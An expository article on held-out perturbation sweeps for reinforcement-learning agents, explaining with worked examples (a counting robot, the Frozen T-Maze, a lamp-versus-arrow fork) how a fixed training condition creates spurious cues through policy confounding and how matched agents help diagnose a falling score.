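# Testing reinforcement-learning agents across perturbation levels to find reliance on spurious cues

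## Training at one level and testing at many

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. Researchers often train such programs under a fixed disturbance, such as noisy sensors or motors that sometimes misfire, because the real world has disturbances too. In a held-out perturbation sweep, they stop all learning, set the disturbance to values that never occurred in training, and record the program's score at each one. They do this to find out whether the program learned the intended skill or came to depend on a spurious cue, a feature that predicted reward in training but that the designers didn't mean it to use.

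### A robot that slips

In an example task, a simulated robot must walk to a mark 90 paces ahead and stop within eight paces of it. The agent is the program that controls the robot. At every step it receives an observation (a camera image, joint angles, a clock reading) and issues an action, here a command to take one pace or to stop. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one attempt, which begins at the starting line and ends when the robot stops or has used up 300 commands. The agent gets a reward of 1 for stopping in the right place and nothing otherwise.

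The return is the total reward over an episode. In this task, the average return equals the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot does what it should. In many walking tasks the two differ, because the robot earns reward for all the ground it covers and can collect a good deal before falling over.

Now the simulator replaces 10% of the commands at random. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this perturbation in tests on four simulated walking bodies. With a set probability, the simulator discards the policy's action and executes one drawn uniformly from all possible actions. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a replaced command does not move the robot.

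At least two policies solve the task at 10%. One uses the camera and stops when the robot reaches the mark. The other ignores the camera and stops after exactly 100 commands, because 100 commands with one in ten lost make 90 paces on average. The number of lost commands varies from episode to episode, but seldom by enough to matter, and the counting robot stops in the right zone 99.5% of the time. Counting is a shortcut (and an instance of policy confounding, in which an agent's own habits make a cue reliable). Nobody could pick it out from the training scores. Changing the level, the share of commands that the simulator replaces, separates the two at once:

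| Commands replaced | Success, camera policy | Success, counting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% (training level) | 100% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 100% | 36% |
| 30% | 100% | under 1% |

Each column of scores is a response curve. Oddly, the counting robot fails in the top row, where there is no disturbance, because it overshoots by ten paces.

High training scores can hide large differences between real agents. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that all reached optimal reward in training but performed drastically differently in testing. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports scores on the Atari game Breakout with "sticky actions", where the game has a set probability of ignoring the new command and repeating the previous one. Two agents trained without stickiness scored 350.6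 and 302.8 points, but at 25% stickiness they scored 25.6 and 26.1.

The collapse of these two agents is not enough to show that they had learned little more than a timed sequence of moves. Agents that had trained with gradually increasing stickiness, and so had met the 25% level before, typically scored only 50 to 65 there. Compared with these matched agents, meaning agents trained at the level of the test, the two collapsed agents look worse by a factor of about two, not twelve or fourteen. Scores also depend partly on the seed, the random starting point of a training run. An agent from another seed reached 130 at 25% stickiness, though that test was also outside its training conditions.

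### A family of environments with one parameter

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. This describes one environment, but a sweep needs a family of them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bases its framework on the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a parameter c, the context. The simulator picks c at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed throughout. The transition rule, the rewards, the starting states and what the agent observes may all depend on c. For the robot, c is the share of commands replaced, and only the transition rule depends on it.

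An experiment then has two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. The expected return of a policy π in the environment with context c is

J(π, c) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], with actions from π and next states from the environment with context c,

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the length of the episode. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the average of this quantity over C_train minus its average over C_test. If the two sets are identical the gap is zero whatever the policy does, and that is the formal version of the complaint about scoring an agent where it trained. They also warn against relying on the gap alone, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero too.

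In the design studied here, C_train contains a single value, c₀, and C_test contains many values, none equal to c₀. The response curve is J(π, c) as a function of c, with π frozen. Averaging over C_test would lose most of the information. For example, the counting robot's three held-out scores average about 12%, which does not show that it fails at zero disturbance.

Kirk and colleagues choose not to treat each episode's random seed as a context, although in principle one could when an environment is random. The robot may therefore train for a million episodes at one perturbation level and meet a million different patterns of lost commands, but still meet only one context. This fits a further finding of *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that the usual ways of adding randomness do not necessarily prevent overfitting or even detect it.

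Using a single number c also assumes that everything else about the perturbation stays fixed. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over sixty test tasks, groups disturbances by whether they affect what the agent observes, the action it sends or the environment itself. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of algorithms and tests, specifies each perturbation by its source, the quantity it changes, how the simulator constructs it, its magnitude, how often the simulator redraws it, an optional schedule and a random seed. A sweep should vary only the magnitude (or the frequency, for lost commands). For example, losing 10% of commands in scattered single steps creates a different environment from losing 10% in one long burst, though both would appear at "10%" on the horizontal axis.

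Some designs give the agent the perturbation level as an input. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) gives the example of a robot that senses the weight of its load and adapts its movements. This doesn't help an agent trained at only one level, because the input is the same in every training episode and the agent has no chance to learn what a different value means.

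### Interpolation, extrapolation and domain randomization

Kirk and colleagues classify test protocols by how many contexts the agent trains on (one, a small set, or the whole range) and by where the test values lie relative to the training values. If an agent trains with anywhere from 5% to 20% of its commands replaced, a test at 12% is interpolation, because it is inside the training range, and a test at 40% is extrapolation.

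With two parameters, a test can also fall between interpolation and extrapolation. In their example, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. They call a test with both at 0.5 combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has trained on each value but never on the two together.

Training only at 10% leaves no range to interpolate within, so testing at any other level is extrapolation. That includes 11%, which hardly differs from the training level, and 0%, which most people would regard as the easy case. The classification shows only whether a test level is inside or outside the training range, so its distance from c₀ has to be read from the curve.

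Kirk and colleagues are pessimistic about extrapolation because they think standard methods give no reason to expect correct behaviour at entirely unseen values. They observe that benchmarks with a single training context and many test contexts mostly vary appearance, such as colours and camera angles, while the underlying task stays the same. For environments that a program generates entirely from a random seed, they found no benchmark that trains on one context and tests on all of them, probably because it would be too hard.

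The camera policy in the example works at every level because the right behaviour, stopping at the mark, is the same at all of them. When the right behaviour changes with the level, an agent that uses no shortcut may still fail away from c₀, so a bad score there is not proof of a shortcut.

Domain randomization means training across a range of levels instead of one. It comes from robotics, where engineers use it to transfer policies from a simulator to a physical machine. Kirk and colleagues describe its basic form as making a training set with more than one context and sampling from it at random. If the simulator drew a new replaced share between 0% and 30% for each episode, the 100-command rule would fail in about 44% of training episodes, and the agent would earn more reward by using the camera.

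Training across a range of levels is harder and often needs much more experience. It also leaves open how the agent will behave at levels outside that range. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, some of the methods train a humanoid robot on ground friction between 0.2 and 1.1 and on delays of one to three control steps. The test conditions include friction of 0.1 and a delay of four steps, both outside those ranges.

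### Tests that resemble a held-out sweep

A common way to test a learned model is a random split, in which training and test cases come from the same distribution. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used this method with CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated stages. Agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 stages and then played unseen ones. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 training stages and still noticeable at 16,000. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a smaller split, with 40 starting positions for training and 40 unseen ones for testing in a grid of four rooms.

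A random split is good for detecting memorisation, but it cannot detect reliance on a cue that holds throughout the distribution, because the cue also holds in the test cases. The counting robot will pass on a thousand new landscapes if they all have the mark at 90 paces and 10% of commands lost.

A worst-case attack searches for the disturbance that most harms the particular policy under test, whereas a plain sweep applies disturbances chosen without regard to the policy. Gu and colleagues describe the attack as a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary, and in one version they let a language model choose the disturbances. Chen and colleagues write out the corresponding training objective, which is to find the policy whose return is highest in the worst environment of a permitted set.

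An adversary allowed to replace up to 10% of commands would defeat the counting robot by replacing none of them. An attack can therefore expose a shortcut, but it gives only the policy's lowest score, not how the score changes with the perturbation level. Varying the attack's strength produces a curve, but each point on it is a worst case, so comparing two policies means comparing their scores under different disturbances.

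The training-level sweep is the design most easily confused with the held-out sweep, because both produce a plot with disturbance on the horizontal axis. In a training-level sweep, the experimenter trains separate agents at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and gives them all the same test. A held-out sweep tests one policy at several levels. In a grid with training levels as rows and test levels as columns, a held-out sweep covers one row and a training-level sweep covers one column. The agents in that column may each have picked up a different cue, or none. The diagonal contains the results for agents tested at the level they were trained on.

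Chen and colleagues use both designs. By default, they train on the undisturbed task, freeze the policy and test it on a fixed grid of disturbances, with five seeds and 20 episodes per condition. For corrupted or delayed rewards, they instead disturb the training and test on the normal task, because a frozen policy no longer learns from reward, so corrupting the reward during testing cannot change its actions.

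Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) show in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that the best score in a column of the grid is not always on the diagonal, where the training and test levels match. They built 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, some by adding random noise to the transition probabilities so that normally impossible moves could occur. For each noisy game, they compared agents trained in it with agents trained in the noise-free original, averaging over 500 agents. In several cases, the agents trained without noise scored higher. On one of the PacMan layouts, they did so at both noise levels, with either of two learning algorithms and either of two exploration strategies.

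Their analysis suggests that exploration explains the difference. Agents trained without noise did as well as the matched agents, or better, when both had tried much the same actions in the same situations. They did worse when they had missed situations that the matched agents had explored. A matched agent is therefore a useful comparison, but its performance is not an upper limit.

### From one environment to many

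For most of its history, reinforcement learning trained and tested agents in the same environment. In 2011 Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a designer with unlimited access to a simulator can tune an algorithm until it suits that simulator and little else. In the extreme, a program with the optimal solution built in would beat every program that learns. They proposed drawing test environments from a distribution, and credited Falkenauer with identifying the problem in 1998. They were less worried about a learned policy overfitting its data, which they thought was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning because a simulator can always supply fresh data.

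Large neural networks undermined that confidence. The CoinRun results appeared in 2018, as did *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, which found that deep networks overfit even standard simulated environments but generalise well once the training data are diverse enough. Other work of the period tested agents under deterministic, random and extreme settings. Yet Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2021 that much current research still evaluated policies on exactly the environment in which they had trained. The default protocol of Chen and colleagues (2026) is effectively a held-out sweep, but they use it mainly to rank algorithms by robustness, and a ranking does not explain why any particular policy failed.

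## How a fixed training condition creates misleading cues

Stopping after 100 commands worked for the robot in training because the simulator always lost 10% of commands and the robot always walked straight ahead. If it had sometimes turned back, a count of 100 would have been a poor guide to its position. An agent's own behaviour can therefore help create the cue that later misleads it. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) named this effect policy confounding and defined it mathematically.

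### Forgetting the signal in the Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small grid maze. At the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It must then travel right and finish at the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal and −1 for the wrong one, with 0.1 subtracted for every step, so shorter routes give a higher total reward. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. It can remember the signal because its input includes a stack of past observations.

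While the agent is still exploring, it has to remember the signal all the way to the end, since it may wander into any cell after either signal. Later it settles on one short route for green and another for purple. If the two routes don't overlap, the agent can tell from its location which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

Suau and colleagues test for this habit by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower routes. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the correct goal, but one that goes by location alone will continue to the purple goal if it slips onto the purple route after a green signal. The agent could have taken these detours in the original maze by moving down twice or up twice, so the test stays within the task it trained on.

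### What a representation can leave out

The definition of policy confounding starts from the idea that a state is a list of variables. In the maze, these are all the locations, signals and actions so far. A state representation Φ keeps some of the variables and drops the rest, as a neural network does when it learns to ignore part of its input. Φ is Markov if the variables it keeps predict the next reward and the next representation as well as the full state does. In symbols, for all states s and s′ and every action a,

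R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a).

In the maze, the initial signal and the current location together satisfy both equations, and the agent needs both variables. Suau and colleagues call such a representation minimal.

A representation is π-Markov if the equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. For example, if a policy never leaves the starting cell, nothing changes, so a representation with no variables is π-Markov. Under the optimal policy for the maze, location alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards.

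Policy confounding is the gap between what a representation predicts under π and what it predicts in general. To express this, Suau and colleagues use the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for setting a variable by outside intervention. An ordinary condition such as "location = green goal" picks out the occasions when the policy brought the agent to the green goal. By contrast, do(location = green goal) covers every state with that location, including states that the policy never reaches. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

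R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of the next representation. At the eighth step in the maze, leaving out the cost of steps,

R^π(L₈ = green goal) = +1, but R^π(do(L₈ = green goal)) = +1 or −1.

Under the learned policy, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so it always earns +1 there. If someone instead places the agent at the green goal, the signal may have been purple, in which case the reward is −1. The agent's location then no longer indicates the reward.

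Theorem 1 in *Bad Habits* connects these definitions. It states that if a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, as location does in the maze, then the policy must be confounding that π-Markov representation. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the smaller representation would predict correctly in every state, visited or not. It would then be Markov in general, so the larger representation would not be minimal.

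The theorem shows that a policy can make an important variable look unnecessary. Experiments are needed to determine whether a learning algorithm will then drop the variable.

A confounded representation can also include a variable that the task never requires. In another of their examples, an agent follows a fixed route through a maze with no randomness, so it is always in the same cell at step t and can use the time step instead of its location. The counting robot does much the same thing, but with noise added. Its count does not quite meet the strict definition because it is not an exact substitute for position, but the robot fails only one episode in 200 as a result.

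### When agents form the habit

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds, with 10 seeds each, using two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a deep Q-network (DQN). PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from episodes that the current policy has just produced. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, which stores past experience, including experience from earlier policies.

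The Frozen T-Maze was one of three worlds, along with Key2Door and Diversion. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near the beginning of a corridor and opens a door at the far end. It can't see whether it has the key, so it has to remember where it has been. In training it always starts at the left end, but in the test it starts in the second-to-last cell, without the key. In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid with two rows and seven columns. The best route stays in the top row, but in the test an obstacle forces the agent into the bottom row. The agent can always see its row and column, so poor memory can't explain a failure in Diversion.

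In all three worlds, PPO's test score initially rose with its training score, then fell once the agent had committed to one route. DQN still performed optimally in both the training and test versions long after it had converged, but this depended on the size of its replay buffer. In the T-Maze, it kept its test score with 100,000 stored experiences. With 10,000, the score declined because the buffer soon contained little except the latest, nearly identical routes.

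A drop in score could have other causes, so they also examined the trained PPO network. They gave it the same stack of observations twice, switching only the remembered signal, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the network's action probabilities in the top right cell of the maze, late in the route. By 100,000 steps this influence had disappeared, while the signal's influence at the starting cell had grown. These measurements are better evidence of a shortcut than the test scores alone.

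The remedies tested all broaden the agent's experience. DQN with the small buffer kept its test score in the T-Maze when it continued to explore on 10% of steps. For PPO, replacing the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time during training stopped the test score from falling in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but failed in Key2Door. A 20% chance of a random action is itself a fixed training level, so the same kind of disturbance can remove one cue, such as location in the T-Maze, and make another usable, such as the robot's count of commands. Enough noise will also change which policy is best.

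Other experiments also suggest that broad experience helps. Weltevrede and colleagues found that agents with a more diverse replay buffer did better from new starting positions, even in room layouts they had never seen, while their training scores hardly changed. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a method that begins each training episode with pure exploration. This also improved generalisation, although training on more states can make an agent's estimates of future reward less accurate.

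### Why PPO formed habits

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) traced much of PPO's trouble to a detail of its usual implementation. An action's Q-value is the average return after taking it. PPO normally uses the advantage instead, which is the Q-value minus the average return over all the states that look the same to the agent. Researchers subtract this average to make learning less noisy, but Suau showed that the subtraction also counteracts policy confounding.

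The numerical example is a version of Key2Door with a visible key and only two actions, left and right. The table describes an agent at location 6, beside the door, that considers its location but ignores the key.

| Chance of the best action at each step | Arrivals at location 6 with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
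| 60% | 93.1% | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the policy improves, location becomes an almost perfect sign that the agent has the key. The Q-value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row, so an agent that learns from Q-values gets the same push towards "move right at location 6" from each of many successful arrivals. An agent that learns from advantages learns almost nothing from a success it already expected, but a lot from a rare arrival without the key.

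Both methods would produce the same average update given unlimited data, but they differ in practice because a small batch of experience may contain no cases where the agent arrives without the key. In Suau's experiments, agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three grid worlds, while agents trained on Q-values did badly. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

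PPO had failed in the earlier experiments even though it uses advantages. Suau attributes this to most PPO programs rescaling the advantages within each batch, which cancels their benefit. In Key2Door, the agents did fail the test when the rescaling was on. This result qualifies the claim in *Bad Habits* that on-policy learning makes these habits likely, because how likely they are depends on settings that many researchers leave at their defaults. Two PPO agents trained at the same perturbation level may therefore rely on different cues if their settings differ. Suau doesn't claim that using advantages guarantees an agent will avoid spurious cues.

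The table also suggests why random actions failed to help in Key2Door. With two actions available, half of the random replacements are the best move anyway, so an otherwise optimal agent with 20% of its actions replaced still makes the best move 90% of the time. At that rate it has the key on 99.9% of its arrivals at location 6, so the noise produces almost no counterexamples. The original Key2Door differs in some details, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

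### Habits and built-in cues

Some cues are present whatever the agent does. In one variant of CoinRun, for example, the designers always put the coin at the far right of the stage. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that language-model agents learned to pick a tool because of superficial features of the prompt that were correlated with the task in the training data. This shortcut largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time.

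One way to tell the two kinds of cue apart is to run a different policy at the training level, such as a random one, and check whether the cue still predicts reward. In the T-Maze, location stops revealing the signal when the agent moves at random, so that cue comes from the agent's habits. Many cues come partly from habits and partly from the environment. In Suau's version of Key2Door, even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its arrivals at location 6, because of where the key is and where the agent starts. More exploration can weaken a cue that comes from habits, but not one fixed by the environment, such as a coin that is always on the right.

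The counting robot's cue is a mixture too, and a held-out sweep changes only the part that comes from the simulator.

### When a change of level exposes a cue

Collecting more episodes at the training level may not help. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that data from one fixed policy can fail to distinguish two models of an environment, however much data there is. Their example has two actions, "wait" and "run". In one model, running reveals a cue from the first observation, and in the other it gives a random result. A policy that always waits produces the same data under both models. An observer who starts out thinking the models are equally likely will still think so after a million episodes, even though the policy visits every state of the more complicated model. Running once after a wait could show which model is correct.

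A learner in the T-Maze faces a similar problem. The rules "the green goal always gives a reward" and "the green goal gives a reward after a green signal" fit every episode of the learned policy equally well. Their predictions differ only in episodes produced by a disturbance such as the ice.

A new perturbation level can have the same effect as the ice, because both are interventions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) formalises shifts in an environment as interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of a causal model. In a sweep, the perturbation level is the part that changes, from the training value c₀ to c.

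Not every intervention will expose a given cue. Suppose that a frozen policy π acts only on a cue z, and that z is enough to predict what happens next while π is in control. Let P_c(r, z′ | z, a) be the probability at level c that action a leads to reward r and a new cue value z′. If

P_c(r, z′ | z, a) = P_c₀(r, z′ | z, a)

for every z and a that occur, and episodes begin with the same cue values, then each step of an episode has the same probabilities at both levels. The average return must be the same as well, so J(π, c) = J(π, c₀), and the agent's reliance on z will not show in its score. A new level can expose a cue only if it changes how the cue relates to reward, now or later in the episode, in situations that the agent actually reaches.

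Two kinds of action noise in the T-Maze illustrate the condition. In one sweep, the simulator discards a share of the agent's moves. The agent stays on its usual route, so its location still indicates the signal and it goes to the correct goal. Its score falls as the noise level rises, but only because each discarded move adds a penalty of 0.1. In the other sweep, the simulator replaces moves with random ones, which can move the agent from the green route to the purple route. Its location then no longer reliably indicates the signal, and the agent begins to choose the wrong goal.

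The choice of perturbation matters in the same way for the robot. If the experimenter blurs the camera and still drops 10% of commands, the counting policy will score 99.5% at every level of blur, while the policy that looks for the mark may get worse. A sweep over blur would make the shortcut look like the more robust skill. Before a sweep, an experimenter should consider which cues the perturbation could break. Some cues may also hold at every level of every available perturbation.

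Suau and colleagues separate tests on unfamiliar paths through a familiar environment from tests with new dynamics, but a sweep across perturbation levels mixes the two. They describe an office robot that normally fetches coffee through a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies. Policy confounding explains this failure on an unfamiliar path. A robot trained only on dry floors that slips on a wet one, however, faces new dynamics. Raising action noise sends the agent along unusual paths and also changes the dynamics, so a lower score may come from either.

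### What a steady score would require

Two lines of theory concern what an agent must have learned if it does well under many conditions. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) considered agents that have to work out which of several environments they are in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, good policies in both pass through that state, and the wrong action there loses enough reward. They proved that a policy close to optimal in both environments must then have different memory contents in that state depending on which environment it is in.

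ForkWorld is a corridor that ends in a fork, with the "up" and "down" commands swapped in one of two environments. In tests over eight seeds, agents without memory succeeded 19% of the time, which is worse than choosing a branch at random. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When those agents returned to the fork after trying a branch, a simple classifier identified the environment from their internal state with 97% to 100% accuracy.

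The T-Maze requires this of an agent only when there is ice, because without ice the two routes never bring the agent to the same cell with different moves to make. Training at several levels can therefore force an agent to keep information that it could discard at one level, if the levels create conflicts of this kind. The theorem doesn't apply when one action is good enough everywhere.

Yamin and colleagues summarise an earlier, more general result by Richens and Everitt. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under a sufficiently rich family of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This gives some theoretical support for reading a flat response curve as a good sign. But a sweep over one number is a very small family of interventions, and an agent may need little causal knowledge to do well across it, as the counting robot's flat curve under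 camera blur shows.

### Evidence from larger systems

Suau and colleagues designed their grid worlds to bring out policy confounding, and they leave open how widely it occurs in realistic settings. Suau repeats this caution in *Breaking Habits*, which uses the same three worlds. Neither paper measures how common the effect is in large systems, and other evidence is mostly indirect.

Some of the evidence is older than the theory. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) discusses the Brute, a program that exploited the lack of randomness in Atari games by memorising good sequences of actions. Testing with sticky actions distinguished the Brute from agents that responded to the screen. Suau and colleagues also point to agents that used a game's timer or background clouds to choose their moves, and to simulated robots that failed when they started from positions outside their usual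 trajectories. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) considers a simple remedy for the robots' problem: starting some training episodes from states that other trained agents have reached.

*Thinking Seeds* (2026) reports that training also narrows the behaviour of language models, with a model's partial solutions concentrating on fewer paths as on-policy training proceeds. When an earlier version of the model wrote the first half of an answer, the final version could reach solutions that it rarely found on its own. Policy confounding arises when experience is narrow, but these results don't show that the models learned to rely on spurious cues.

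Drone racing is a closer parallel. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a policy trained on many tracks with PPO policies trained on one track each. On unseen tracks, the multi-track policy succeeded 69.8% of the time, while the single-track policies never succeeded. They then added a gate to one drone's training track, exactly on the path it already flew. The drone could have flown through the gate without changing course, but it lost stability afterward and crashed. Another drone turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track, in the direction its training track had required.

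Green and colleagues conclude that the single-track policies had in effect memorised one trajectory, as the theory predicts. However, the extra gate is a less clean test than the ice in the T-Maze. The policy's input includes the positions of the next two gates, so the new gate also produced observations that the drone had never received in training. These could make a drone crash even if it did not rely on any spurious cue.

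## What a falling score can and cannot show

The drone may have crashed at the extra gate because it had memorised a path or because its inputs were unfamiliar. A falling response curve is similarly ambiguous. A shortcut is only one of at least four reasons an agent may score worse away from its training level.

### Four causes of a fall

A spurious cue may have stopped working, as the counting robot's does when the simulator drops more or fewer commands than in training.

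A score may also fall because the perturbation makes the task harder for any policy. *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics* (2024) describes agents that adjust an optical experiment until the light reaches a target power. In a simulated version, the researchers made each adjustment fall short by a random amount and trained agents at several noise levels. Returns were generally lower at higher noise levels. Each agent had trained at its own level, so unfamiliar conditions can't explain the difference. The effect of noise depended on the target power. For a moderate target, the real experiment's noise level made almost no difference, and the learning curves clearly changed only when the noise was two or three times as high.

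Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contextualize Me* that in extreme cases no policy can succeed. They trained an agent on a standard simulated pendulum and then changed one physical quantity at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its normal value. The agent did badly when the pendulum's maximum speed was below 0.7 times normal, and abruptly did better above that value. One agent's scores can't show whether the task itself becomes feasible at that point or only this agent's way of solving it begins to work there.

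A third possibility is that the policy suits the training level but not the new one. *Image-based wavefront correction using model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two agents that correct distorted light waves using noisy images. They were trained at different signal-to-noise ratios, where a higher ratio means a cleaner image. The agent trained on cleaner images did better above a ratio of 20, and the one trained on noisier images did better below it. This can happen without either agent relying on a spurious cue. Heavy smoothing, for example, helps with a grainy image but removes detail from a sharp one.

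Benjamins and colleagues show that such conflicts are sometimes unavoidable. For any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both, or the best action differs in some state. In their smallest example, an action that earns 10 in one context earns 1 in another because it leads to a different state. An agent that chooses its action from the state alone must choose the wrong action in one of the two contexts.

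Finally, the inputs may be outside the range used in training. Training does little to determine how a network responds to such inputs, so a robot that has learned to stop at the mark may fail to recognise it through heavy camera noise. Inputs at easier levels can also be outside the range, as when an agent trained only on grainy images is given clean ones.

### Two tasks with the same curve

A small example shows how little we can learn from the curve alone. A robot comes to a fork and earns a reward of 1 for taking the correct branch. The designers want it to follow a worn arrow on the floor, which is right 85% of the time. A lamp on the wall also points to the correct branch with probability 1 − p, where p is the perturbation level. The robot trains at p = 0.1.

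At that level the lamp is right 90% of the time, so training rewards the robot for following it. When the lamp and arrow disagree, the lamp is more often correct, so the robot earns the most reward by ignoring the arrow.

| p | Follows the lamp | Follows the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.1 (training level) | 90% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 85% |

The two curves cross at p = 0.15, so an experimenter who tested only up to p = 0.1 would conclude that the lamp-follower was the better agent at every level. In the full table, the lamp-follower's steady decline looks like good evidence of a shortcut.

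In a second version of the test, there is no lamp, and the arrow is now always right unless the simulator flips it, which happens with probability p. A robot that follows the arrow scores 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% at the same five levels. It is doing exactly what its designers wanted, but its response curve is identical to the lamp-follower's. Running more episodes would not distinguish the two robots, because it would only measure the same curve more precisely.

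Statistical methods for diagnosing prediction models run into the same difficulty. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide an increase in error into three parts. Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on input x under each. S is a distribution over inputs that are common in both. Then

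increase in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term is large when the test contains more of the familiar cases that the model already found hard. The middle term measures a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and the last term reflects poor results on inputs that were rare or absent in training. In the running example, a model trained on data from West Virginia predicts employment with 70% accuracy there but 61% in Maryland.

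If x is whatever the robot follows at the fork, the method assigns the whole increase in error between p = 0.1 and p = 0.3 to the middle term in both tasks. The lamp and the arrow each still point left half the time, and only their relationship to the correct branch has changed. The method therefore can't distinguish a spurious cue that failed from an intended signal that became noisier.

It is more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the inputs it confidently assigns to the test set are the new ones. An experimenter could do the same with an agent's observations, but the agent's actions affect what it observes next. A robot that takes a wrong turn because of a bad cue will soon be somewhere unfamiliar, so the experimenter should check the observations from just before the first mistake.

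Averages can also fail to show where the errors are. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that looks for the subgroups in which performance has dropped most, and then for variables that explain the drop. At the fork, the revealing subgroup is the episodes in which lamp and arrow disagree, which make up 36% of episodes at p = 0.3 if their errors are independent. The lamp-follower is right in 29% of those episodes and the arrow-follower in 71%. But one would have to suspect the lamp already to think of sorting the episodes this way.

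### What a matched agent adds

A second agent, trained at the test's perturbation level, can distinguish the two fork tasks. At p = 0.3 with the lamp present, this matched agent learns to follow the arrow and scores 85%, 15 points more than the lamp-follower. In the task without the lamp, the matched agent scores 70%, the same as the agent trained at p = 0.1, because there is no better policy to learn.

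Two different gaps are involved here. Let π be the policy trained at level c₀, and π_c a policy trained at the test level c. In the notation used earlier, where J is the expected return,

gap to the training-level score = J(π, c₀) − J(π, c)

gap to the matched agent = J(π_c, c) − J(π, c).

The gap to the training-level score shows how much performance the agent will lose if conditions change. Anyone deciding whether to use the agent in rougher conditions needs that number, whatever the cause of the loss. The gap to the matched agent shows how much better an agent could have done at level c if it had trained there. A diagnosis should start from this second gap, because it excludes the loss that a matched agent would also suffer.

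The two are related by

J(π, c₀) − J(π, c) = [J(π_c, c) − J(π, c)] + [J(π, c₀) − J(π_c, c)].

The last bracket compares two agents, each tested at its own training level, so it measures how much harder the new level is. For the lamp-follower at p = 0.3, 15 points of the 20-point fall are the gap to the matched agent and 5 are added difficulty. Without the lamp, added difficulty accounts for all 20 points. Difficulty can also account for most of a fall in practice, as it did for the two Breakout agents tested with sticky actions.

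*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for testing prediction models in changed conditions, recommends the same comparison, in which the test data stay fixed and the training data change. One of its tasks is to find wheat heads in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the crop grows densely. If the North American fields happened to be denser, a model would do worse on them even if it had trained only on North American images. Comparing a European-trained model's scores on the two regions would therefore exaggerate the effect of training on a different region.

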